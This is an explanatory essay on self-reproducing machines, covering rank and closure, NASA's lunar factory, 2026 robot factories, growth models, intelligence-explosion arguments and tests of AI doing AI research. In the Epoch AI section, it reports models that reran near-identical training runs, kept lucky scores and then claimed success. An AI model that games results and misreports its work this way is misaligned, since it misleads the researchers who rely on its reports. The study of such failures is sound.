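Kabamba and colleagues proved that a machine's offspring have a lower rank than their parent unless the parent meets a threshold, the full rank. In the workshop, the threshold is 2. The lathe has rank 1, so its offspring have rank 0 and its line ends with them. The robot meets the threshold, so it can have offspring that reproduce as well as it does, but its line will also end if it makes only lathes.

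The loss is also irreversible. If a lathe could build a robot, its line of descendants could continue forever, so the lathe would have had full rank from the start.

Much of this follows quite directly from the definitions. It is useful in practice because engineers can calculate the threshold for a particular set of machines, which von Neumann never did. Kabamba and colleagues also derived the minimum amount of information needed to specify a machine whose descendants don't degenerate. But rank measures only the ability to keep reproducing, so a machine of full rank may be useless for anything else.

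A robot's rank also depends on the resources it is given. The robot that reproduces by inserting a fuse has full rank only because somebody supplies it with nearly finished robots. So we can't tell whether a robot can reproduce without knowing what it receives ready-made.

### An arm that builds an arm

Kabamba and colleagues applied the theory to a simulated two-jointed robot arm that moves in a plane. The arm picks up the components of another arm and puts them in place. It reproduces successfully if every component ends up within an allowed distance of its correct position.

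Without correction, the geometry of the arm made the errors grow from one generation to the next until reproduction failed. When the arm could sense its errors and adjust its movements, it kept reproducing. The calculated thresholds correctly predicted both results.

Suppose, for example, that each new arm has 1.5 times its parent's error plus 0.1 mm of new error, and that an arm works only if its error is below 1 mm. With correction, the parent measures each part after placing it and removes 80 percent of the error.

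```
without correction:   next error  =  1.5 × error + 0.1
with correction:      next error  =  0.2 × (1.5 × error + 0.1)
```

| Generation | Error without correction (mm) | Error with correction (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 1.32 (fails) | 0.029 |

Without correction, the fifth generation fails. Halving the fresh error to 0.05 mm through more careful work only delays the failure to the sixth generation. With correction, the error stays below 0.03 mm however long the line continues. In this example, removing just 40 percent of the error each time would be enough to keep every generation within the limit.

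However, the arm has to measure against a standard that doesn't drift, such as the wavelength of a laser. If each arm copies its ruler from its parent's ruler, errors in the ruler can build up just as errors in the arm can.

Parts can correct some errors in assembly. When a toy brick is placed slightly off, its studs guide it into position as it is pressed down. A robot that builds with such bricks can be quite inaccurate without passing its errors on, but whoever makes the bricks has to be precise.

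Machines can also produce work more accurate than themselves. Nineteenth-century engineers made flat metal plates without a flat plate to copy. They took three plates, compared them in pairs and scraped away the high spots. Two plates can fit each other perfectly if one is domed and the other is hollow, but if all three fit one another in every position, they must all be flat. So physical copies need not get worse.

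### Closure

A self-reproducing system's closure is the share of its parts, energy and information that it supplies for itself. Freitas and Merkle describe what full closure requires for each of these.

- For parts, the system has to make every component of itself from the materials around it.
- For energy, it has to generate enough power, in the right form, to run all that work.
- For information, it has to control the whole process without instructions from outside.

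A system with full closure still takes in ore and sunlight, but it has to collect and process them itself. *Are self replicating machines feasible* adds that a factory with full closure must make its components and all the tools that make them.

Engineers designing a factory that copies itself have to check whether it can make every kind of part it needs, in large enough numbers and fast enough. If the factory makes only 20 ball bearings a day and its copy needs 10,000, the bearings alone will take 500 days.

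Freitas and Merkle describe Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, as having nearly complete closure in the manufacture of cars. Iron ore, limestone, timber, coal and rubber came in from Ford's own mines, forests and plantations, and finished cars came out. But to reproduce itself, the complex would also have had to produce steelworks, glassworks and machine tools.

### NASA's lunar factory

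In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team tried to design a factory that could copy itself on the Moon. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) describes one version that starts as a 100-ton "seed" and grows outward in a circle.

1. Paving robots melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of flat slabs.
2. Mining robots dig up soil around the edge and carry it in.
3. A chemical plant separates the soil into useful elements.
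4. A fabrication plant turns these into parts, tools and electronics.
5. Assembly robots put the parts together to make more of the factory or other products.

Solar panels power the factory, and a central computer runs it. The team assumed the seed could make 100 tons of its own components in a year.

The team proposed reaching this goal in four phases, which also give us a way to compare later machines.

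| Phase | What the robot receives | What it has to make |
|---|---|---|
| A | Finished parts and subassemblies | A copy of itself |
| B | More kinds of finished parts | Copies and useful products |
| C | Metal bars, sheets and ingots | All of that, including every part |
| D | Ordinary soil and ore | All of that, including the metal and chemicals |

Phase A also includes a "Fertility Test", in which the copy has to build another copy. Building one isn't sufficient, because a robot might pass on its shape without passing on its ability to reproduce. (A robot of rank 1 would pass the first half of Phase A and fail this test.)

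Phase C is much harder than Phase B because each new machine adds to the list of things to make. A robot that has to make its own gears needs a gear cutter, so it also has to make the gear cutter's parts. Suppose a robot has 1,000 kinds of part. If the machines that make them add 500 new kinds, the machines that make those add 250, and so on, the list ends at about 2,000 kinds, but it would grow forever if each round added more new kinds than the last.

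In practice, the chain of machines needed to make other machines must end somewhere, since the world's factories together make all the machines that factories use. The NASA team relied on this argument but noted that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be. Those factories also depend on human workers, who do much of the work.

### The last few per cent

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that factories could make 90 to 96 percent of what they needed. Engineers call the rest "vitamin parts", after nutrients such as vitamin C, which people have to eat because their bodies can't make it. Typical examples are computer chips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make.

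Materials show the difficulty most clearly. Suppose a lunar factory is half iron and one-thousandth copper. The Moon's dark plains, where the NASA team planned to build, have soil that is 13.2 percent iron but contains only 14.4 parts per million of copper. If the factory recovers 93 percent of each metal, then for every kilogram of new factory it needs

```
for the iron:     0.5   / (0.93 × 0.132)      =   4 kg of soil
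for the copper:   0.001 / (0.93 × 0.0000144)  =  75 kg of soil
```

The factory has to process 75 kg of soil to get one gram of copper. If the copper comes from Earth, 4 kg of soil is enough to supply the iron.

The NASA team calculated how much soil a complete factory would have to process for each kilogram of its own mass. A factory that used the same 84 elements as American industry would need nearly 3,000 kg. The team's simplified design, which used only 18 elements, needed 45 kg. Yet in every case they examined, the factory could get over 90 percent of its materials from between 2 and 14 kg of soil.

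Chips are also difficult because the machines that make them are so heavy. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it, several tons compared with several ounces. A robot that needs a few grams of chips would therefore need tons of extra machinery, which its factory would also have to reproduce. Forty years after the NASA study, *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) still proposed bringing computers, chips, sensors and general wiring from Earth.

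Supplying vitamin parts gets harder as factories multiply. If a 100-ton factory makes 96 percent of itself, its offspring needs only 4 tons of vitamin parts, but a thousand such factories would need 4,000 tons. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) concludes that the chips alone would become too expensive to launch within a few decades, so the Moon would soon need its own chip-making machines. It also suggests starting with simpler machines that can't reproduce and having each generation build a more advanced one until the system reaches full closure.

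Closure isn't necessarily easier for a more capable machine. According to *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022), a more complex system can usually work with simpler inputs, perhaps even raw materials, but it also has more parts to reproduce. For example, a robot with a laser can cut its own metal, but each copy it builds also needs a laser.

A design program that scores robots only by speed might choose a motor whose magnets contain a rare metal that the robot's factory can't obtain. The new robot would be faster than its parent but unable to reproduce. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that the need for closure favours common minerals, and simple machines over sophisticated ones. A program that designs self-reproducing robots would therefore also need to score how easily each robot can make the next one.

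### Machines that have physically replicated

The Penroses' plywood blocks, which Scientific American's *Go Forth and Replicate* counts as physical replicators, need no computer or motor. Loose blocks shaken in a box knock against each other without joining. If the box also contains a pair already hooked together, the pair tilts its neighbours so that they hook together in the same way.

Freitas and Merkle describe robots that students built from LEGO and operated by remote control in an arena one metre square. One design has only five pieces to assemble: a left part, a right part, a bumper, a controller and a connector. It also uses fixtures, such as a specially shaped ramp. Such fixtures can guide parts into place, which reduces the need for accurate movement.

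In 2005 Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University demonstrated a robot made of identical cubes, each 10 cm wide. According to Protein's *First Self-Cloning Robot*, each cube can swivel, attaches to others with electromagnets, and contains a microprocessor with the same instructions. The robot bends over, picks up loose cubes and stacks them into a copy of itself. The Engineer reports that the copy helps to finish building itself, because the robot can't reach over another robot of its own height.

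In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard reported replication in clusters of living cells from frog embryos. The clusters swim with tiny beating hairs and push loose cells into piles. The cells in a large enough pile stick together and become another swimming cluster within about five days. Round clusters produced at most two further generations. An evolutionary algorithm tested many shapes in simulation and selected a C shape, which gathers cells better. When the researchers cut clusters into this shape, the line lasted up to four generations.

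The algorithm's C shape improved replication, but the offspring were round again because the cells' DNA didn't encode the new shape. In von Neumann's machine, by contrast, every later generation inherits a change on the tape.

None of these replicators is close to full closure.

| Replicator | Parts it received | Source of energy | Source of instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose blocks | Shaped blocks | A person shaking the box | The shapes of the blocks and the first pair |
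| LEGO robot | Five finished pieces | Batteries | A person with a remote control |
| Cornell cubes | Complete cubes with motors and processors | Electricity from outside | A program already in every cube |
| Frog-cell clusters | Living cells | Food stored in the cells | The cells' own biology and, for the C shape, a computer search |

The Cornell robot did not have to copy its program, which NASA's Phase A would have required, because every loose cube already contained a copy. The experiments show that physical machines can assemble copies of themselves when the parts are few and easy to join. None of these machines attempted the separate task of making a motor or a processor.

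### The robot factories of 2026

Companies were advertising robots that build robots long before 2026. Freitas and Zachary (1981) reported that the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC had announced a plant near Lake Yamanaka where industrial robots would make other industrial robots "virtually without human intervention". FANUC still expected to employ 100 supervisors there in the first year.

The best-documented of the new plants is UBTECH's in Liuzhou, which opened on 12 September 2026. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) describes it as capable of producing 10,000 humanoid robots a year, with one coming off the line every ten minutes. We can check whether these figures agree:

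```
10,000 robots  ×  10 minutes  =  100,000 minutes  =  about 1,670 hours
```

That is about 208 eight-hour shifts, so one shift a day would be enough. Running day and night at this speed, the line would produce more than 52,000 robots a year. The figures are therefore consistent, but they describe the plant's capacity, not its actual output or customer demand.

Ten minutes is also the interval between finished robots, not the time it takes to build one. Kanchwala reports that each robot is tested for more than four hours. To finish one every ten minutes, the plant must be testing at least 24 robots at any time.

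Despite the company's slogan, UBTECH's humanoids mainly move materials. According to Kanchwala, two models, the Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2, unload, stack and carry them. Final assembly uses collaborative robot arms, driverless vehicles, rotating worktables and power-assist manipulators. People probably still do part of the assembly, because a power-assist manipulator typically bears a load's weight while a person guides it, and collaborative arms are designed to work near people.

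The plant makes Cruzr robots and uses Cruzr robots to carry materials, so the robots help make more of their own kind. But this is far from a Cruzr building another Cruzr. The robots unload materials that arrive from outside, so other factories have already done much of the work that NASA assigned to Phases C and D. UBTECH supplies the designs.

The Chinese car maker XPENG has made a similar announcement. Electrical Technology's *China Builds First Factory Where Robots Build More Robots* (2026) reported in October that XPENG had begun automated production of its IRON humanoids. UBTECH's plant had opened a month earlier, and FANUC had announced one in 1980. Whether XPENG's factory is the first therefore depends on which jobs the robots do, and "automated production" could mean carrying boxes or assembling an entire hand.

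In Munich, Agile Robots uses robots to assemble other robots, including its Agile ONE humanoid. Koetsier (2026), in *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots*, saw robots working on the production lines, while people still did the hardest jobs, such as building the hands and final assembly. The company aims to ship thousands of units this year. Koetsier says it combines German engineering with the speed of Chinese supply chains, so it too relies on human engineers and outside suppliers.

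These plants could become much more automated without coming much closer to full closure. Even if robots took over every job in final assembly, the plants would still need chips, bearings and motors from other companies. Assembly is also some way from complete automation. Hands are a particular obstacle, because a humanoid would need good ones to take over the jobs people still do on the line.

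## How fast machines would develop if they designed and built their successors

UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou can make 10,000 robots a year. At that rate it would make 100,000 in ten years, but its annual output wouldn't increase, because the plant can't make another plant. These numbers would be very different if robots could also build the plants or design better robots.

Replication produces more machines of the same kind, while redesign produces better machines but not necessarily more of them. If a redesign also makes the machines better at designing, the next improvement may come sooner. These three processes have different growth formulas and different limits, though people often treat them as a single runaway process.

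### More machines

```
a factory that makes r robots a year:         robots     =  r × t
a factory that copies itself every T years:   factories  =  2^(t/T)
```

Here t is the time in years. Growth in the first line is linear, because the number of factories never changes. In the second line it is exponential, because every new factory also makes factories. If T is one year, one factory becomes 2 after a year, 4 after two years and 1,024 after ten. NASA's 1980 study assumed a doubling time of about one year for its lunar factory.

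Now suppose such a factory has to import 4 percent of its mass, mostly chips and bearings. Each imported ton supports 25 tons of factory, so

```
new factory per year  ≤  imports per year / 0.04  =  25 × imports per year
```

The table shows what happens to a 100-ton factory if its suppliers can deliver any amount, and if they can deliver only 40 tons a year.

| Year | Size with unlimited imports (tons) | Imports needed that year (tons) | Size with at most 40 tons of imports a year (tons) |
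|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 4 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 8 | 400 |
| 3 | 800 | 16 | 800 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 32 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 64 | 2,600 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 128 | 3,600 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 2,048 | 7,600 |

The limit makes no difference for the first four years. From the fifth year, the factory can add only 1,000 tons a year, so its growth becomes linear. If it made 99 percent of its own mass instead of 96, each imported ton would support 100 tons of factory, but growth would still be linear. If the suppliers increased their deliveries by 10 percent a year, the factory would eventually grow by about 10 percent a year too, however quickly it could copy itself.

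The table also assumes that nothing wears out. If a tenth of the factory needs replacing each year, and the replacements contain the same share of imported parts, growth stops at 10,000 tons. At that size, replacements use up all 40 tons of imported parts.

Lack of room can also slow the growth of replicators. *More Recent Developments*, a review of work on self-reproducing machines since the 1960s, describes a 1974 proposal by the computer scientist Michael Arbib for signalling to other civilisations. Machines would fly outward from a planet and reproduce each time they had travelled a fixed distance, keeping the same spacing on an expanding sphere. The sphere's surface area grows with the square of its radius, so if the machines travel at a steady speed, their number grows with the square of the time. In the long run, this is much slower than exponential growth.

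### Better machines

Suppose the designers, whether people or a fixed program, stay the same and produce one new design a year. How quality grows depends on how much each design adds to it.

```
same amount each time:       quality  =  q + d × n
same percentage each time:   quality  =  q × (1 + g)^n
```

Here q is the quality at the start, n is the number of redesigns, and d and g are the amount and the percentage that each redesign adds. A robot that walks at 1 metre a second and gains 0.1 metres a second each year will reach 2 metres a second after ten years. If it gains 10 percent each year instead, it will reach 2.6 metres a second. No robot can improve forever in a single measure such as walking speed, because motors and materials have physical limits.

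Redesign can also affect replication. If a better design cuts a factory's copying time from a year to six months, ten years of copying produces over a million factories instead of 1,024. For the factory with limited imports, faster copying would be useless after the fourth year. A new design would help much more if it replaced an imported bearing with one the factory could make.

Redesign is slow in ordinary factories because someone has to refit each production line for the new product. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler pointed out that a universal constructor avoids much of this delay. He was considering self-reproducing spacecraft that a civilisation might send to other stars. Even if the journey took so long that a craft was out of date on arrival, its owners could send it the latest designs by radio and it could build them there. Tipler therefore argued, in a passage quoted in *More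 Recent Developments*, that in a fundamental sense such a machine "cannot become obsolete".

On Earth too, the owners of a thousand universal constructors could send all of them a better motor design in seconds, and each could start building it from the materials it had. An old constructor might work more slowly than a new one, but it could build its own replacement. However, this works only for designs that the constructor can build, and somebody still has to deliver any part it can't make.

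### Better designers

When machines improve their own designing ability, the rate of improvement depends on the ability they have already reached. Call that ability A. A simple model is

```
increase in A per year  =  k × A^p
```

The number k sets the initial speed, and p determines how strongly current ability affects further progress. In this table, A starts at 1 and initially increases by 0.1 a year.

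| p | Kind of growth | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3 |
| 1/2 | Faster than linear, slower than exponential | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| 2 | Faster than exponential | 2 | 10 | No value |

When p is 2, the formula gives infinite ability in year ten. No real machine could have that, so something the formula leaves out must slow the growth before then. The four kinds of growth look much alike for the first five years, so it would be hard to tell from a few years of data which one was happening.

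The value of p depends on two opposing effects. A better designer gets more done in a year, but each improvement usually takes more work than the last because the easy ones are made first. If doubling A doubles both the work done per year and the work needed to raise A by another 10 percent, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If the work needed more than doubles, each 10 percent gain takes longer than the one before. If it grows by less than that, each gain takes less time.

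Experiments with evolving software give some reason to expect diminishing returns. According to *More Recent Developments*, artificial evolutionary systems have so far produced an initial burst of novelty and then more or less stabilized. But those programs change mostly at random, so they may be weak evidence about a machine that understands what it is changing.

For robots, the time it takes to build and test a design also matters. Suppose a machine takes two years to design its successor, and each later machine takes half as long as the one before. Ten generations of design then take just under four years. If building and testing each generation takes another six months, the total is nine years. By the tenth generation, design takes only a day or two, but building and testing still take six months, so there are only about two generations a year. Programs avoid most of this delay, unless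 they need lengthy training before they work.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The best-known argument that machines would improve faster and faster comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

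Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything after the first such machine. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, a critic of the idea, explains in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that the writer Vernor Vinge adopted Good's argument and predicted that each machine would create a more intelligent successor in less time than the last.

By Good's definition, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than any one person could. But large groups of people, working for decades, would have built the first one, and a machine that can outdo any one of them can't necessarily outdo all of them together. Copying helps, because someone with one such program and enough computers can run ten thousand copies of it.

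Even a machine that always designs a better successor need not start an explosion. If the first successor scores 10 points higher than its designer, and each later gain is half the one before, every machine is better than its parent, but the line never gets more than 20 points above where it began. An explosion needs gains that don't shrink in this way. The gains must also be in the ability to design, because a robot with stronger legs may be no better at designing legs.

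Other inputs, including computers, experiments and parts, have to keep up too, and the machine has to be able to do the whole job. Suppose a research project takes ten months, with six spent writing code and running tests and four spent choosing what to try and judging the results. If machines do the coding and testing ten times faster but people still have to do the choosing and judging, the project takes 4.6 months, or about half as long. Even if the machines did their part instantly, the project would still take four months.

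### Can AI do AI research?

Researchers can test this last condition on language models, where the designer and the product are closest to being the same thing. If a language model can find a better way to train language models, a model trained that way can continue the search. Some steps in this loop already work. Klainerman gives the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which has proposed changes to algorithms used to train the language model it runs on.

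The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could find a new training method from scratch (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on graphics processors, the chips that run most AI experiments. Each model had to invent a method that did better than a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

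On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But the method made training much slower, and at equal training times the figure fell to 15 percent. The model also seems to have copied earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported success. They had repeated almost identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and kept the best ones. If scores typically vary by one point either way, the best of 20 runs will be nearly two points above the average even when the method does nothing. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A person would therefore have to check all such results, which reduces the time that the models save. The problem of judging a design also recurs here, since a designer that accepts lucky scores as improvements will pass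 on useless changes.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried it but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks, though they say recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

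*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Princeton University, used less narrowly defined problems. It gave an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

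They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their research decisions were much worse. They thought of hypotheses similar to the human authors' first ideas, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. When automated reviewers criticised a study's design, the agents added caveats to the text and kept the design. Both agents stopped with more than half of the model budget unspent.

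Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways, so the failures weren't specific to one model. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents didn't, which suggests that even specialists can underestimate these systems.

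In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported similar results from a test with 25 machine-learning research problems. Agents had 12 hours and powerful processors to develop their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell below the target.

### Faster development with people still involved

Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and found evidence that models have a large effect on the speed of AI development, even if they are poor at research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

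The figure of two is quite uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the scores, and it falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

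The assessment is compatible with the failed research papers. In the ten-month project example, machines doubled the speed of the work without choosing any research questions. Kirgis and colleagues mention a real case in which OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. People were still directing the work. Such gains can be large, but they level off unless machines also take over the choosing and judging.

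*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives the "pretraining loss" of the company's models over time. This measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss is better. The record runs from the first Claude model, in 2023, to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model has a much lower loss than earlier ones and scores well above Anthropic's best released model on a combined measure of ability.

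Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms and not only from more computing, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. A better algorithm can run on computers that already exist, but if progress came only from bigger computers, a model couldn't speed up self-redesign much until somebody had built the chips and power stations. The loss curve doesn't show how many of the better algorithms came from people and how many from machines. It also leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

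### Do more researchers need more computers?

Even if better algorithms need no new computers to run on, finding them takes experiments, and experiments take computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula for this that comes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

```
software progress  ∝  (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45
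```

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. Ten times as much labour with the same computers gives about 3.5 times as much progress, and a hundred times as much gives under 13 times, because researchers need computers to test which of their ideas work.

Tadepalli uses the formula to question METR's figure of 80 percent. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has reason to buy more computing for them. If labour and computing both double, progress doubles, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46 percent. After allowing for the extra computing, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

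Under the formula, an explosion is also less likely if the number of computers is fixed. Suppose a designer twice as able does twice as much research work. The rate of progress then rises by 46 percent instead of doubling, so progress accelerates only if the next improvement takes less than 46 percent more work than the last one. But the exponents are estimates, and a better algorithm can reduce the computing each experiment needs, which has the same effect as adding computers.

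Past inventions give mixed evidence on whether limited computing would slow progress. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates the computing used to develop 36 innovations in two well-known language models. Among innovations that needed substantial resources, the computing required doubled every year. But Barnett found that a cap on computing alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Presumably many useful ideas took little computing to test.

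Some algorithms also work well only on a large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. In training runs of about 10^15 calculations, the LSTM needed about 6 times as much computing to match the transformer. At 10^17 it needed 28 times as much, and extrapolating to the scale of the first transformers, in 2017, gives 91 times. So part of what looks like progress in algorithms depended on bigger computers, and a machine redesigning itself on a fixed stock of chips wouldn't get that part.

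Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this counts against an explosion driven by software alone, but thinks the effect is small. AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and their computing power doesn't grow much in that time, so the measured gains should come mostly from the algorithms. Davidson is guessing about how the companies measure progress, and asks them to publish data that would settle the matter.

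### Forecasts of the pace

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months (Patel, 2026). Earlier that year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects the automation of research to compress so much progress into a single year that AI will at least equal the best human experts in every field by 2030.

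Patel bases this largely on how quickly AI has advanced in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he has argued for a year and a half that present models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work.

Two weeks after the essay, Patel hosted a conversation between the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave around 20 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by next year AI will be able to control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. Both men consider the gap between their probabilities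 fairly small, and even Erdil's 20 percent is a substantial chance of so large a change within about two years.

Klainerman doubts that the process will sustain itself at all. He grants that programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve can now improve parts of the machinery they learn with. But he says people supply the objectives, such as fewer errors or faster code, and that great scientific advances don't come from pursuing a fixed objective. He asks what score a program could have maximized to discover calculus, or to get from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, people will make the major improvements in AI that require new ideas.

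He also compares self-improving AI with attempts to create life in a laboratory. Chemists have made many of the components of a cell, but nobody has got them to sustain one another.

The comparison is weaker than the point about objectives, because those chemists start from simple molecules, while AI companies already have a working research process. The companies can speed up that process by handing more of its steps to machines, long before it runs without people.

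Patel and Klainerman draw opposite conclusions from the same advances in mathematics. Which of them is right depends largely on whether improving AI is more like proving a stated theorem, where a program can check each attempt, or inventing a new concept. Kirgis and colleagues say that nobody knows how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is raising scores on well-defined measures. If most of it is raising scores, the failures in their experiment may slow development only a little. Klainerman's objection is serious if the largest gains come from new concepts.

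Progress in robotics may depend less on new concepts than on a supply of parts. Many goals in robot design, such as speed, cost and the weight a leg can carry, are easy to measure, so a program can make a lot of progress without anything like a new theory of physics. But a person or machine still needs parts to build the robots.

UBTECH could raise its output about fivefold by running its line day and night, but only once. To keep doubling production, robots would have to build the factories as well. Going from 10,000 robots to a billion takes about 17 doublings, or 17 years at the one-year doubling time that NASA's team assumed for its lunar factory. If better designs cut the doubling time to three months, it would take a little over four years.

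NASA's figure was an assumption about a factory that nobody has built, and both calculations leave out imports. A billion robots, each with 10 grams of imported chips, would need 10,000 tons of chips. If chip production grew by 20 percent a year and robots took a fixed share of it, robot production would grow at the same rate, doubling about every four years. A much more capable designer could change that by designing a robot that needs fewer chips or finding a simpler way to make chips, but it would still have to wait for somebody to build and test the equipment.

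## What would steer machines that redesign themselves

If robots multiplied from 10,000 to a billion, deliberate design and selection could make the billion quite different from the first 10,000. In deliberate design, a person or a machine chooses a goal and writes a description of a robot that meets it. In selection, copies differ, and the kinds that spread best become the most common, whether or not anyone wanted them. Both can happen at once. For example, a company might design a robot to clean floors, while selection favours the copies that spend the least time cleaning.

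### Selection among copies

Selection requires three conditions:

- offspring inherit their parent's description;
- the descriptions vary;
- some variants leave more copies than others.

Suppose the supply of parts keeps the population at 10,000 robots, and every robot wears out and must be replaced once per generation. In 100 of them, a change to the tape speeds up copying by 5 percent. These variants make 105 copies in the time 100 ordinary robots make 100, so they get slightly more than their share of the parts.

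```
variants' share after n generations  =  1.05^n / (1.05^n + 99)
```

| Generation | Variants | Ordinary robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9,900 |
| 50 | 1,038 | 8,962 |
| 100 | 5,705 | 4,295 |
| 150 | 9,384 | 616 |
| 200 | 9,943 | 57 |

The variants become the majority in generation 95. If only one robot had the change at first, it might well break down before making any copies, but a variant that survives this early stage will probably take over.

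A self-reproducing machine can copy itself faster if it loses a part that copying doesn't require. Suppose von Neumann's extra device D is a water pump that takes up a twentieth of the building time. If an accident deletes D from the tape, the machine still reproduces, and does so about 5 percent faster. After 200 generations hardly any machine has a pump, even though the pump was the reason people wanted the machines. Freitas and Merkle point out that the place for D on the tape makes von Neumann's machine a general-purpose factory and also gives it the potential to evolve.

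Something similar has happened in software. In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray let self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time in Tierra, the simulated world that McMullin and colleagues later used. Copying was slightly unreliable, so the programs varied. According to *More Recent Developments*, faster copiers evolved, and so did small parasites that could copy themselves only by using their neighbours' code.

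UBTECH's robots don't meet these conditions. If somebody fits a screw crookedly in one robot, the next robot is still built from the company's files, so it doesn't inherit the fault. A robot that carries boxes unusually well doesn't have more offspring either. Customers may prefer one model to another, which is a kind of selection among designs, but people decide each time whether to make more.

Evolution by selection requires unequal copying as well as inheritance and variation. Taylor notes that if the surroundings do all the copying, every pattern may be copied equally well, which leaves nothing to select. A photocopier, for example, copies good and bad poems equally well.

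Central design can also change direction much faster than selection. A company that controls the description can put a better motor into the whole next generation instead of waiting 95 generations for it to spread. But if a million robots each redesign themselves, they will produce many different designs, and the ones that spread best will become common even if every robot was designing for some other purpose.

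### Three kinds of replicator

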